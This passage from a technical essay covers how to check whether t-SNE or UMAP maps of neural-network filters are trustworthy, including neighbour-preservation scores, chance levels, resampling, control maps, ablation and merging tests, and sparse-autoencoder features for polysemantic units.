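4. Score every map against the table for 5 and for 10 neighbours. Keep each filter's own score as well as the average.
5. Recalculate the table from resampled images, and repeat the procedure on control data.
6. Choose one map by a rule fixed in advance, such as the lowest cost at a perplexity of 10. Costs at different perplexities aren't comparable, because the target probabilities are different.
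7. Report the settings, the average scores with their chance levels, the range over the 20 runs, the results for the controls, and the worst-placed filters. Give the original distance for every pair or group that the text discusses.

The last part of step 7 is probably the most useful, because a reader who knows that two filters have a correlation of 0.95 hardly needs the map to see that they are alike.

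### Three ways to score the neighbours

Let N be the number of filters and K the number of neighbours to compare. Write Hᵢ for the K filters nearest to filter i by the original distance, and Mᵢ for the K nearest on the map. Neighbour overlap is the average share of names that appear on both lists:

Overlap = (1 / NK) Σᵢ |Hᵢ ∩ Mᵢ|

Some researchers instead report the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of names the two lists share divided by the number of different names across both lists. *Nonlinear dimensionality reduction and Bayesian optimization for accelerating design of materials* uses it with K = 5. The two figures are easy to confuse. If two lists of ten share five names, the overlap is 0.5 but the Jaccard similarity is 5/15, or 0.33.

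Overlap treats every error alike, so a false neighbour that is really the 11th nearest filter counts as much as one that is the 63rd. Trustworthiness and continuity, which *A New Method for Performance Analysis in Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (2017) credits to Venna and Kaski (2001), also measure how large each error is:

Trustworthiness = 1 − c Σᵢ Σⱼ (rᵢⱼ − K), for filters j in Mᵢ but not in Hᵢ

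Continuity = 1 − c Σᵢ Σⱼ (sᵢⱼ − K), for filters j in Hᵢ but not in Mᵢ

Here rᵢⱼ is the position of filter j in filter i's original list, and sᵢⱼ is its position in the list from the map. The constant c = 2 / (NK(2N − 3K − 1)) makes the worst possible score 0 when K is less than half of N.

Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours, and continuity penalises missing ones. For example, filter A's three nearest filters might be B, C and D in the original table but B, C and Q on the map. Q is 40th nearest to A in the original table, and D is fifth nearest on the map. The overlap for A is 2/3. The penalty is 40 − 3 = 37 for the false neighbour Q and 5 − 3 = 2 for the missing neighbour D. In a layer of 64 filters, the largest possible penalty for one filter with K = 3 is 60 + 59 + 58 = 177. A's trustworthiness is therefore 1 − 37/177 = 0.79, and its continuity is 1 − 2/177 = 0.99.

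On a filter map, a false neighbour could lead someone to call two filters redundant when they have little in common, and a missing neighbour could lead them to overlook a near-copy. Minch considers trustworthiness the more important of the two measures, especially for small K, and this seems right for anyone who draws conclusions from tight clumps.

All three scores use only the order of the distances. In a deep layer where almost every pair of filters is equally far apart, a map could score well by reproducing an order that is mostly noise.

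### What chance would produce

If a map placed the filters at random, each of a filter's K map neighbours would have a K/(N − 1) chance of being on its original list. With ten neighbours, that chance is 10/63 (about 16%) in a layer of 64 filters and 10/511 (about 2%) in a layer of 512, so the same overlap is much better evidence in the larger layer. Subtracting the chance level from the overlap gives a score called the local continuity meta-criterion. An overlap of 50% scores 0.34 for 64 filters and 0.48 for 512.

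Trustworthiness and continuity have a much higher chance level, because most of a random map's errors are smaller than the worst possible ones:

| Score with K = 10 | Random map of 64 filters | Random map of 512 filters |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Continuity | 0.53 | 0.50 |

A trustworthiness of 0.75 therefore sounds respectable, but for 64 filters it is roughly halfway between a random map and a perfect one.

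The choice of K affects the result too, and someone could pick the value that makes the map look best. *Efficient visualization of chemical space*, which evaluates maps of molecules, avoids this by summarising the overlap across all neighbourhood sizes. For a small layer, K = 5 and K = 10 are probably enough if the report gives the results for both.

### Why an average can hide badly placed filters

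If 60 filters had a trustworthiness of 1 and the other four had 0, the average would still be 0.94. Those four could easily be the most important, such as an outlier or a filter halfway between two families.

*Channel Charting* (2018), a study of how to locate radio users from their signals, describes the whole-map score as the average of separate scores for each point. Colouring each filter by its own score therefore takes no extra calculation. But a single filter's score is noisy. On a random map of 64 filters, about three would keep at least four of their ten original neighbours by chance.

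*Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă, 2026) gives another reason to look at individual points. A layout can stretch the data in one direction and squeeze it in another, and the distortion can change abruptly between clusters. The paper's software draws an ellipse at every point to show the local stretching. In a test on two simulated clusters of 500 points, one ten times as spread out as the other, UMAP drew the clusters at similar sizes. The ellipses were smaller in the wide cluster, which correctly indicated that the same distance on the map represented a larger original distance there. The method needs enough neighbours around each point to estimate an ellipse, so it may not work well with 64 filters.

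Sankaran and colleagues also look for neighbourhoods that the layout has broken up. A simple way to do this for a small layer is to draw a line on the map from each filter to its two nearest filters in the original table. That makes at most 128 lines, and any long line marks a close pair the map has separated.

### When a small change makes a filter jump

A filter can also have a reasonable position that would change completely if its descriptor were slightly different. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) studied such jumps in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*. t-SNE normally positions only the points it receives. Liu and colleagues keep the other points fixed and calculate where one point would go if its descriptor changed. They call the result a LOO-map, for "leave one out".

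When a descriptor changes gradually from one cluster's centre to another's, its point can jump across the gap instead of crossing it gradually as it should. This happens when two competing positions, one in each cluster, both have low loss. A filter halfway between two families may therefore appear to belong firmly to one of them. Liu and colleagues also found a second kind of jump, which breaks continuous data into small false groups.

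Each point gets two scores. The perturbation score is the furthest that the point moves when its descriptor is changed by a moderate amount in several directions. The singularity score measures sensitivity to tiny changes. It is 1/λ, where λ is the curvature of the cost around the point in its flattest direction. If λ is close to zero, the cost is nearly flat in that direction, so a tiny change to the descriptor could move the point a long way.

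To test the perturbation score, Liu and colleagues mapped images by the features of a network trained on CIFAR-10, and added photographs of textures, which belong to none of the dataset's ten classes. t-SNE put many of the textures inside the clusters of ordinary objects, and the perturbation score helped identify them. They used the singularity score to choose the perplexity for single-cell data. As the perplexity rose, the score's highest values fell and small false clusters disappeared from the map.

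These results are encouraging, but the method assumes that changing one point barely moves the others. Liu and colleagues checked this only on datasets of at least 500 points, and one filter among 64 could have a much larger influence than one point among 500. The assumption is unnecessary in a small layer, because t-SNE can be rerun for each altered descriptor with every point free to move. Six altered versions of each of the 64 descriptors would require 384 short runs, all starting from the finished map.

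*Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* describes a method that compares each point's surroundings before and after the layout, and flags the point if the two match no better than they would in shuffled data. This gives a cut-off for calling a point badly placed, which the scores by Liu and colleagues don't provide on their own.

### Comparing runs by their neighbours

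Rotating or mirroring a t-SNE map doesn't change its meaning, so comparing the coordinates of two runs doesn't show whether they agree. The overlap formula can measure their agreement if the neighbour list from the second map replaces the one from the original distances. The chance level is still 16% for 64 filters and ten neighbours.

Counting how often each pair of filters are neighbours across the 20 runs is also useful. A pair that is together in only three runs should be left out of any conclusions, and even a pair that is together in all 20 needs checking against the original table, because t-SNE can make the same mistake every time. Krug and colleagues did 100 runs but scored only the coloured pictures, so their results don't show whether the same units stayed together.

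### Resampling the images behind the descriptors

Resampling the images tests how much the distances depend on the choice of images, which changing the starting layout doesn't test. If the descriptors come from 1,000 images, the user can draw 1,000 at random from that set with replacement, so some images appear more than once and about 37% don't appear at all. The user then recalculates the distance table and the neighbour lists, and repeats the process perhaps 100 times.

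This check should start with the original distances, without t-SNE. A filter might have a correlation of 0.52 with one filter and 0.50 with another. With 1,000 images, each correlation is uncertain by about 0.02, so another sample of images could easily reverse their order. If a filter's nearest neighbours by the original distances keep changing from sample to sample, no layout can make them reliable.

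The user should resample whole images rather than separate patches, because patches from one photograph resemble each other. For the same reason, medical images should stay grouped by patient. The user should not resample the filters. DynamicViz, one of the methods Liu and colleagues compare with their own, resamples the points, which in a filter map would remove about a third of the filters from each run and duplicate some of the rest. Resampling only covers chance variation within one collection of images. A map made only from images of faces would easily pass this check even with the layer's wheel detectors in the wrong place.

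A more detailed method can identify which images influence the map most. Zabel, Hennig and Nieselt (2026), in *Visualizing stability*, calculate how far each t-SNE point would move if any one number in the descriptors changed slightly. Their first example had eight points, each a stage in the growth of a bacterium, described by the activity of 396 genes. The method traced much of the layout to a set of genes that produce an antibiotic. It also showed that the sixth stage had an uncertain position between the groups on either side of it. In a filter map, images would take the place of genes, so the method could show that a group of filters depended on a few odd photographs.

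Zabel and colleagues distinguish this from variation between runs. Their calculation describes small movements around one finished map, so it can't predict a jump to a different layout or replace repeated runs.

### Control maps

A control map uses the same procedure on data that lack the structure of interest. If the control looks much the same as the real map, the groups need another explanation. Each control deals with a different one:

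| Control | What stays the same | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The same layer before training, with the same images | Network design, images and layout settings | The groups don't depend on training |
| Each unit's responses shuffled across all images | How strongly and how often each unit responds | Units are grouped only by their general level of activity, or t-SNE has made clumps from unrelated points |
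| Each unit's responses shuffled among images of the same class | Each unit's preference for particular classes | Neighbours share a class preference and nothing more |
| Each image's responses shuffled across units | How strongly each image excites the layer as a whole | Units look alike only because some images excite everything |
| Each filter's weights shuffled within the filter | The sizes of the weights | A weight map reflects the sizes of weights and not their patterns |

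Reports should describe the shuffling exactly. In the second and third controls, every unit needs its own random order. If all units get the same order, each pair of responses stays matched, no distance changes, and the control map is identical to the real one. The fourth control needs a new order for every image, and the fifth needs a new order for every filter.

The shuffle within classes is the most relevant one for maps coloured by class. If the groups remain after it, the map shows that some units prefer 3s and others prefer 8s, but not that the units in a group respond to the same particular pictures.

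It is better to compare the real layer with its controls using the original tables, for example by the average distance from each filter to its nearest neighbour. Comparing the neighbour scores of their maps isn't enough, because an untrained layer's map can be accurate even if its filters have little structure. If the user makes 99 shuffled copies and the real layer has a smaller average distance than all of them, the probability of this by chance is 1 in 100. For the untrained control, several sets of random weights are better than one.

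Controls can also expose a weak layout method whose pictures might otherwise seem modestly successful. Krug and colleagues included a baseline that spread the units evenly from random positions and ignored their similarity. Their particle method was meant to bring similar units together, but when it started from random positions on the fully connected layer, it tied with this baseline for the lowest quality.

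### Three alternatives to a scatterplot

A layer of 64 filters is small enough to show without a layout. The four filters from the earlier t-SNE example give this nearest-neighbour list, with original distances in brackets:

| Filter | Nearest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B (1.0) | C (2.0) | D (3.0) |
| B | A (1.0) | C (2.2) | D (4.0) |
| C | A (2.0) | B (2.2) | D (3.6) |
| D | A (3.0) | C (3.6) | B (4.0) |

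The list shows that D is isolated, which a t-SNE map could easily hide. For a layer of 64 filters, a list of each filter's five nearest neighbors has 64 rows and fits on a page or two. Sorting all 2,016 pairs by distance and inspecting the 20 closest is an even simpler way to look for near-copies. Neither list shows much about how larger families of filters relate to each other.

An ordered distance matrix is a better check. For a layer of 64 filters, it is a 64×64 grid in which each cell's colour shows the distance between two filters, darker for smaller distances, and similar filters are in adjacent rows. A group of similar filters appears as a dark square on the diagonal. A circle of edge filters, ordered by orientation, appears as a dark band along the diagonal, with dark patches in two corners where the ends of the circle meet. The band has no gap that a reader could mistake for a boundary.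 The grid shows every distance, but a poor order can scatter a group across it, so the report should state how the rows were ordered. The grid also becomes hard to read for larger layers, since 512 filters have 130,816 pairs.

A dendrogram is a tree that joins the closest filters first and then joins the resulting groups. When the distance between groups is the average distance between their filters, A and B join at a height of 1.0, C joins them at 2.1, and D joins last at 3.5. The height at which two filters first belong to the same branch is their cophenetic distance. D's cophenetic distance to each of the others is 3.5, but the original distances are 3.0, 3.6 and 4.0, so a dendrogram distorts distances too. Its advantage over t-SNE is that its heights have a scale and can be compared with the table. Two filters side by side at the bottom of the tree aren't necessarily similar, because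 the two sides of any branch can be swapped without changing the tree. If the filters form a circle, a dendrogram also has to place some neighboring filters on separate branches.

The list is the best choice for finding duplicates, but I would trust the matrix over either picture to show whether a layer has separate families.

### Why clustering should use the original distances

A program that finds clusters from positions on a t-SNE map inherits all the errors of the layout. Its clusters can change with the map's starting positions, even when the filters stay the same. They will also look convincing when someone colours the map by cluster, because the colours are based on the points' positions on that map.

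Measures of cluster quality have the same problem. The materials study that compared five neighbours also ran k-means with three clusters and calculated silhouette scores on each map. It used these scores as a diagnostic and didn't claim that the materials formed three real groups. A high silhouette score on a map shows that the points form neat groups on the plane, but t-SNE can produce such groups from weakly clustered data.

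Calculations that depend on neighbours on a two-dimensional map have gone wrong in biology. Biologists draw arrows on maps of cells to show how the cells develop, and sometimes calculate the arrows from each cell's neighbours on the map. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, changed the number of neighbours used to make the map. Some arrows then pointed the wrong way, and some maps showed new paths of development.

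The exception is noisy descriptors, where t-SNE may reveal families that the noise hides in the full table. Even then, it is usually safer to reduce the noise with PCA before clustering, keeping many more than two dimensions. Someone who still wants to use groups from the map can find them with half of the images, then use the other half to check whether filters in the same group are closer to each other than to the rest by the original distance.

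## Do neighbouring filters do the same job?

Suppose a filter map passes every check, so that neighbours on the plane really are neighbours by the original distance. Their descriptors are then similar, but "doing the same job" can mean three different things:

- **They respond alike.** The two units are active on the same images and in the same places.
- **They affect the output alike.** Strengthening or removing either one changes the network's answers in the same way.
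- **One can replace the other.** The network works as before with only one of them, perhaps after an adjustment to the weights that read it.

An activation map is direct evidence only for the first claim. In the gradient example, where y = a₁ − a₂, the two units have equal activations but opposite effects, so the first claim is true of them and the second is not. The third is also true. Deleting unit 2 alone changes y, but if its outgoing weight of −1 is added to unit 1's weight of 1, unit 1's weight becomes 0 and y stays the same on every image. Replacement therefore depends on whether the remaining unit carries the same information, even if the two units had opposite effects on the output. The ear and whisker detectors have identical gradients, but neither can replace the other in a photograph that shows only ears.

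### Why removing one unit can miss its function

Suppose units 1 and 2 are identical, and a later part of the network outputs the larger of their activations, which a ReLU network can calculate as a₁ + ReLU(a₂ − a₁). If both activations are 4, the output is 4. It stays at 4 if either unit is ablated, but drops to 0 if both are. Someone who ablates one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the output depends entirely on the pair. With three identical units, ablating any two would also leave the output unchanged.

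The same two units give different results if the network combines them differently:

| Output | Value before | Loss without unit 1 | Loss without unit 2 | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger activation | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Sum of activations | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Smaller activation | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Although the units are identical in every row, the joint loss can be greater than, equal to or less than the sum of the separate losses. The difference depends on how the network combines the units, so it is poor evidence of how similar they are.

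Researchers have interpreted two opposite results as redundancy: removing two units or features together does more damage than the two single removals added together, or it does less. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, found the first result for some pairs of units in the first layer of a small network trained on MNIST, with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units. For one pair, the network misclassified more than half of the 6s only when both units were off. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) interprets the second result as redundancy. It cites earlier work on 20 pairs of related features in a model of cell data, where joint removal always had less effect than the sum, with a median ratio of 0.74. These features were directions found by a sparse autoencoder, not single units.

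Removing two units together can do more damage than the two separate removals combined, even if the units are not alike. Suppose the correct digit leads by 3 points and two unrelated units each add 2 points to that lead. Removing one unit leaves a lead of 1, but removing both puts the correct digit 1 point behind, so the network makes an error only when both are removed. Ablation therefore needs to be combined with a comparison of the units' responses to show whether they do the same job.

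### Activity, selectivity and ablation on the same map

Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues made this kind of comparison in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020). They trained the same small design on MNIST, Kuzushiji-MNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes). Each network had three convolutional layers of 64 filters, two fully connected layers of 512 units and ten outputs. Their accuracies were 99.0%, 95.3% and 91.2%, respectively.

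The researchers ran 9,984 test images through each network and recorded the responses of 17,280 neurons. They then used UMAP with its default settings to place the neurons on a plane according to their responses. The resulting maps mix neurons from all the hidden layers.

Most of the points don't seem to be filters either. Each network has only 192 filters, and the total of 17,280 points equals the number of positions in its activation maps after pooling (12,544 + 3,136 + 576) plus its 1,024 fully connected units. If that is where the total comes from, 73% of the points come from the first layer, and each first-layer filter appears as 196 points.

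Meyes and colleagues coloured each map in several ways. One colouring showed how strongly each neuron responded to a single picture, and another showed its class selectivity:

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the neuron's highest average response to any one class, and μ₂ is its average response over the other classes. A neuron that averages 6 for trousers and 2 for everything else scores 0.5. For the ablation colouring, they switched off each unit and used the change in each class's accuracy in the same formula instead of the average response.

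The colourings didn't match. In the clothing network, the clusters that responded most strongly to a picture of trousers were not the ones most selective for trousers, and the ablation effects formed another pattern. More than twice as many neurons were most selective for trousers as for the other class shown, and almost three times as many had their most selective ablation effect on trousers. Removing some units improved accuracy for the other class. Meyes and colleagues concluded that neither strong activity, nor selectivity, nor the effect of a single ablation is enough to identify an important unit. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review, likewise reports that most single units have little effect on accuracy and that class selectivity doesn't correlate strongly with the effect of ablation.

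The ablation colours show how concentrated the damage from removing a filter is in particular classes, not how large the damage is. Before rescaling, a filter scores 1 if removing it lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on one class and has no effect on the others, but 0 if removing it lowers accuracy by 10 points on every class. The researchers removed whole filters, so all the points from one filter share the same score. A patch of one colour could therefore be a single filter at many positions instead of a group of filters with similar effects.

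They also removed random halves of each layer, 100 times per layer, but they didn't remove the clusters that appeared on their maps. The study is therefore good evidence that how filters respond and how they affect the output differ, but it doesn't test whether neighbouring filters can replace each other.

### Removing a whole neighbourhood

A stronger test removes a group of neighbours and compares the damage with that from removing random groups of the same size. For example, a layer of 64 filters might consist of 16 families of four duplicates, in a network that works only if it keeps at least one filter from each family. Removing a whole family would always cause the network to lose a function. Four filters chosen at random form a complete family only about once in 40,000 draws, so removing random groups would almost never do any damage.

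Removing a group of neighbouring filters could also do more damage than removing a random group if the neighbours are important but have different functions. To rule this out, the experimenter can remove all but one of the neighbours. If they are duplicates, this should do little harm, at least after adjusting the remaining filter's outgoing weights. The random groups should also match the neighbourhood in average activity and in the size of their outgoing weights, because removing a group of weak filters would do little harm whether or not they were alike.

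In a 2019 study, Meyes and colleagues removed groups of filters with similar weights from VGG-19, a large ImageNet network. They used each filter in turn as the centre of a group and removed up to 25% of its layer. The removals did much more damage in two of the deeper layers than in the others. The study did not remove random groups for comparison, so it shows which layers are vulnerable but not whether similar filters share a function.

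### Swapping and merging

Swapping tests whether replacing one unit's activations with another's affects the rest of the network. For each image, the experimenter overwrites unit 1's activation map with unit 2's, rescaled to unit 1's usual mean and spread, and leaves the weights unchanged. For the identical units in the table above, this would change nothing in any row, so the test works however the network combines the units. The baseline is the same procedure with a randomly chosen unit in place of unit 2.

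Published swaps of this kind seem to be rare. The closest result is probably from Babaiee and colleagues, who replaced all the depthwise filters in their networks with eight standard patterns and found that the networks kept most of their accuracy. But each filter kept its own input channel, so this shows only that similar weights are interchangeable in the same place, and doesn't show that one unit can replace another.

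Merging removes one unit and transfers its outgoing weights to another. Suppose unit 2's activation is roughly c times unit 1's plus a constant d, and a unit in the next layer reads them with weights w₁ and w₂. After the merger, that unit reads unit 1 with the weight w₁ + cw₂, and its bias rises by w₂d. The error in its input is

w₂ × (a₂ − ca₁ − d)

With the best choice of c and d, the variance of the part in brackets is 1 − r² times the variance of unit 2, where r is the correlation between the two units. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of unit 2's variance unexplained, and a correlation of 0.5 leaves 75%. Even a large mismatch does little harm if w₂ is close to zero, so two pairs of units the same distance apart on an activation map can differ greatly in how well they merge.

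The sign of the correlation doesn't matter for replacing one unit with another. In the invented table of animals and vehicles, units 1 and 4 have a correlation of −1 because unit 4's response is always 12 minus unit 1's. Unit 1 can replace unit 4 exactly on those four pictures, with c = −1 and d = 12. So 1 − |r| is a better distance than 1 − r for finding replaceable units. But the correlation has to cover every position in the activation maps, because the next convolutional layer also uses where a unit responds.

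Several units can be merged by averaging them, but this weakens the signal if they are only partly correlated. Wang, Šikić and colleagues (2025), in *Forget the Data and Fine-Tuning! Just Fold the Network to Compress*, give the variance of the average of N units, each with a variance of 1 and an average correlation of E with the others:

variance = (N + (N² − N)E) / N²

The average of four units with a correlation of 0.5 has a variance of only 0.625. Wang and colleagues multiply this average by a constant to bring its variance back to 1. This restores the signal's strength but not the differences between the four units.

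### Does pruning similar filters work?

Pruning permanently removes units or weights to make a network smaller. If similar filters can replace each other, pruning all but one of them should reduce accuracy only slightly. Many published methods use this idea, but most retrain the network afterwards, which makes the results hard to interpret.

Retraining can make up for the loss of filters that had no duplicates. In the 2019 study, Meyes and colleagues repeatedly removed a random 25% of the filters in one layer of VGG-19 and retrained the network after each removal. Even with about 80% of the filters gone, the network recovered to within 4 percentage points of its original top-5 accuracy (how often the correct class is among the network's five best guesses). So the smaller networks that Pezzotti and colleagues trained after using DeepEyes are also weak evidence of duplicates.

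Rokh, Azarpeyvand and colleagues (2026), in *SPRUNN*, prune filters whose weights are close to those of the other filters in the layer, then retrain. Their VGG-16 network reached 93.40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 96.33% of its parameters removed, although some of the reduction came from pruning small weights in the fully connected layers. This result supports the similarity measure only if random pruning with the same retraining does worse. It may not, because *Pruning Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that earlier studies found random pruning to be a workable choice.

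Some pruning methods also measure similarity in a way that doesn't identify duplicates. *Loss-Aware Automatic Selection of Structured Pruning Criteria for Deep Neural Network Acceleration* (2025) describes a score that averages a filter's similarity to all the others in its layer. In a layer of 64, a filter with one exact copy and no resemblance to the other 62 has an average cosine similarity of 0.016. A filter with a similarity of 0.3 to every other filter scores much higher, although no single filter could replace it.

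*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) finds each neuron's most similar partner using the cosine between their activation maps. It then prunes a neuron by setting its incoming and outgoing weights to zero, and fine-tunes the network. If the next layer adds the partners together, pruning one removes half their combined signal even when they are identical, and fine-tuning has to restore it.

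### Merging without retraining

Merging filters without retraining tests more directly whether one can replace another. In *Neuron Merging* (2020), Kim and colleagues transfer the outgoing weights of pruned neurons to similar ones that remain. Wang and colleagues group similar channels by their weights, replace each group with its average, and adjust the next layer. With 70% of the weights removed, a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 kept over 80% accuracy, while networks pruned by removing the smallest filters did barely better than chance. Merging also worked better in wider networks, where the channels were more strongly correlated, as one would expect if merging depends on duplicates.

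The results were much less good for LLaMA-7B, a language model. Wang and colleagues removed 20% of it and measured its average accuracy on four tasks:

| Version of LLaMA-7B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 65.55% |
| Pruned by weights and activations (Wanda_sp) | 63.00% |
| Similar units merged | 50.17% |
| Pruned by size of weights | 35.36% |

Guessing would give about 37.5% on these tasks, so merging lost more than half of the model's advantage over guessing. Similar weights were a poor guide to which units were unnecessary. Part of the loss may have another cause, because Wang and colleagues didn't correct the variance in this model, and merging, unlike Wanda_sp, doesn't use sample data.

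In *Cut Less, Fold More*, Saukh, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared merging with pruning by size in more than 1,000 trained networks, keeping the same number of parameters for both. Merging usually gave higher accuracy, especially when they removed a large part of the network, but the advantage sometimes disappeared or reversed, for example at very high learning rates. They also trained 18 small language models with different settings, and merging did better in 16 at 20% compression and in 15 at 50%.

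But merging can beat pruning even if the merged units have nothing in common. Suppose two filters have the weights (3, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. Pruning both, by setting them to zero, gives a squared error of 9 + 1 = 10. Replacing both with their average, (1.5, 0.5), gives 2.5 + 2.5 = 5. Saukh and colleagues use this effect in one of their proofs. They put all the pruned filters into a single group, however different, and show that the weights end up at least as close to the originals as after pruning. Merging random groups of the same sizes would be a better baseline than pruning for testing whether similarity matters.

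*Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* (Kuniya and Ohkubo, 2026) compares two ways of grouping units to merge, by their weights and by their activations on training images. The experiments used fully connected MNIST networks with sigmoid units instead of ReLUs, without retraining after merging. Merging outperformed the pruning baselines, which included random removal.

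Grouping units by weights worked better than grouping them by activations, which is surprising if units that respond alike are the easiest to replace. This may be because the weight descriptor included each unit's outgoing weights as well as its incoming ones. The outgoing weights contain information about how the next layer uses the unit, which activations alone don't provide. Activations were more useful after grouping, when the researchers calculated the weights of the unit that would represent each group.

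## What happens when one unit responds to several things?

A filter map gives every unit a single point, even if the unit responds to unrelated things. Researchers call such units polysemantic, and their positions on a map are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, gives two examples. A unit in InceptionV1, the image network that NeuroCartography maps, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A unit in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

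### Why one unit has several meanings

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has units. A feature here is some property of the input, such as the presence of a cat. Each feature has its own combination of units, and the combinations overlap. In this invented layer, two units represent three things:

| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Telephone detector in the next layer |
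|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Telephone | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| Cat and car together | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |

The telephone detector computes ReLU(0.7 × unit 1 + 0.7 × unit 2 − 0.7). It distinguishes telephones from cats and from cars, although neither unit in the first layer is specific to telephones. It fails only when a cat and a car appear together. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning few are present at once. A larger layer also has room for more features. In a layer of 512 units, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.04, so many features can overlap with little interference.

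Bricken and colleagues show that a unit can be polysemantic even without superposition. Suppose a network has one on-off unit and has to predict which of four equally likely words comes next, and the input always determines the right word. If the unit switches on for only one word, the network can't distinguish between the other three, and its average loss is ¾ × ln 3 = 0.82. If the unit switches on for two words, the average loss falls to ln 2 = 0.69, so minimizing the usual training loss favors a unit with two meanings.

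### One point for two meanings

Suppose unit A responds equally to cats and cars, unit B only to cats, and unit C only to cars, and the dataset has as many cats as cars. A's cosine similarity is 0.71 with each of the other two units, while B and C have a similarity of 0. A map can accurately place A between B and C, but A's position doesn't show that it is similar to B because of cats and to C because of cars. A unit with a single meaning could have the same position. For example, a unit that detects pairs of shiny round objects could respond to both cats' eyes and cars' headlights.

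In a larger layer, t-SNE can hide one of the meanings altogether. If the layer has ten units like B, ten like C, and a version of A that responds to cars 90% as strongly as to cats, A's similarity is 0.74 with the cat units and 0.67 with the car units. At a perplexity of 12, t-SNE narrows A's bell curve until the cat units have 96% of A's probability. t-SNE then averages these probabilities with the ones calculated from the other units' positions, which reduces the cat units' share to about 77%, but A will still probably end up among them.

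The neighbour scores wouldn't reveal the problem. A's ten nearest units by the original distance are the cat units, so with K = 10, a map that places A among them gets a perfect score for A. DORA's averages over a unit's strongest inputs also mix the two meanings.

One simple check is to recalculate the distances on part of the dataset. Without the cars, A and B have identical responses, and without the cats, A and C do. If a unit's neighbours change this much, one position isn't enough to describe it. But the check requires some idea of which images to leave out, and we usually don't know in advance what a unit responds to.

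### Splitting a unit by what activates it

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, find the meanings from the network itself. They assume that each meaning reaches the unit through a different set of units in the layer below, and they use these differences to split it:

1. Take the 100 images that activate the unit most.
2. For each image, calculate how much every unit in the layer below contributes, using activation × gradient. The output in this case is the activation of the unit being split.
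3. Group the 100 lists of contributions with k-means, usually into two groups.
4. Treat each group as a "virtual" unit, and assign any new image to the group whose average list is closest.

In ResNets trained on ImageNet, the images that activated one unit separated into lipsticks and boars, and those that activated another separated into hairy dogs and mazes. Each point in the study's UMAP pictures is an image that activates one particular unit, so the pictures aren't filter maps.

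To evaluate the groups, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part relevant to the unit and used CLIP to compare the crops. PURE's groups were more distinct than groups based on the activations of the unit's own layer. The researchers think this is because activations also reflect irrelevant parts of the image. For example, one unit detected vegetation on the horizon, but its images had less similar activations than they should have because some contained aeroplanes and others boats. CLIP is only a stand-in for human judgement, and Dreyer and colleagues leave human evaluation for future work.

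On a filter map, unit A could then have two points, one next to B and the other next to C. The study doesn't include such a map, and making one would require some care. With two groups, k-means splits every unit in two, including units with only one meaning. Dreyer and colleagues found units in ResNet-50 that responded fairly consistently to lines or to coral-like structures, and splitting these would add near-duplicates to the map. The method can also miss a weaker meaning, because if A's 100 strongest images are all cats, both of its virtual units will be cat detectors.

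### Replacing units with dictionary features

The other approach is to stop treating units as the objects of study. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of ingredients. It approximates the list of activations x as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here b is a constant list, dᵢ is the direction of dictionary feature i, with one number for each unit in the layer, and fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is for the current input. The encoder calculates fᵢ(x) from x with a set of weights and a ReLU. The decoder then multiplies each direction by its activity and adds up the results. In the version by Bricken and colleagues, every direction has length 1, and training minimises

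squared error of the reconstruction + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The second term penalises activity, so most features are inactive for any given input. A higher λ makes the features sparser but the reconstruction less accurate.

In the earlier example, a cat produces the activations (1, 1, 0) in units A, B and C, and a car produces (1, 0, 1). A sparse autoencoder would ideally learn the directions (0.71, 0.71, 0) for cats and (0.71, 0, 0.71) for cars. A photograph of both might produce (2, 1, 1), which is 1.41 times the first direction plus 1.41 times the second. A map of these features has one point for cats and one for cars, but none for unit A, which contributes to both directions.

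Published maps of dictionary features usually embed the decoder directions dᵢ, but a map of the encoder weights can look different. Bricken and colleagues found three features with similar decoder directions whose encoder weights pointed further apart, which helps the autoencoder distinguish them. Features can also be compared by their activations. In a convolutional layer, each feature has its own activation map, so any descriptor based on a unit's activations also works for a feature.

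### Maps of dictionary features in language models

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features on a layer of 512 units in a one-layer language model. They used UMAP to map the directions of all three sets of features onto one plane, which is possible because every direction has one coordinate for each of the 512 units. The map had tight clusters, including one for Arabic script and one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. They took this as confirmation that similar features have similar directions. But UMAP can draw tight clusters from weakly clustered data, so the angles between the directions would be better evidence.

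Other findings from the study don't depend on the map. The smallest dictionary had one base64 feature, the middle one had three, and the largest had many more. Of the three features in the middle dictionary, one responded mainly to letters, one to digits, and one to base64 that encodes ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues also trained a second network from different random weights. The median correlation between a feature and its best match in the other network was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for units. This suggests that the features are not just artifacts of the autoencoder.

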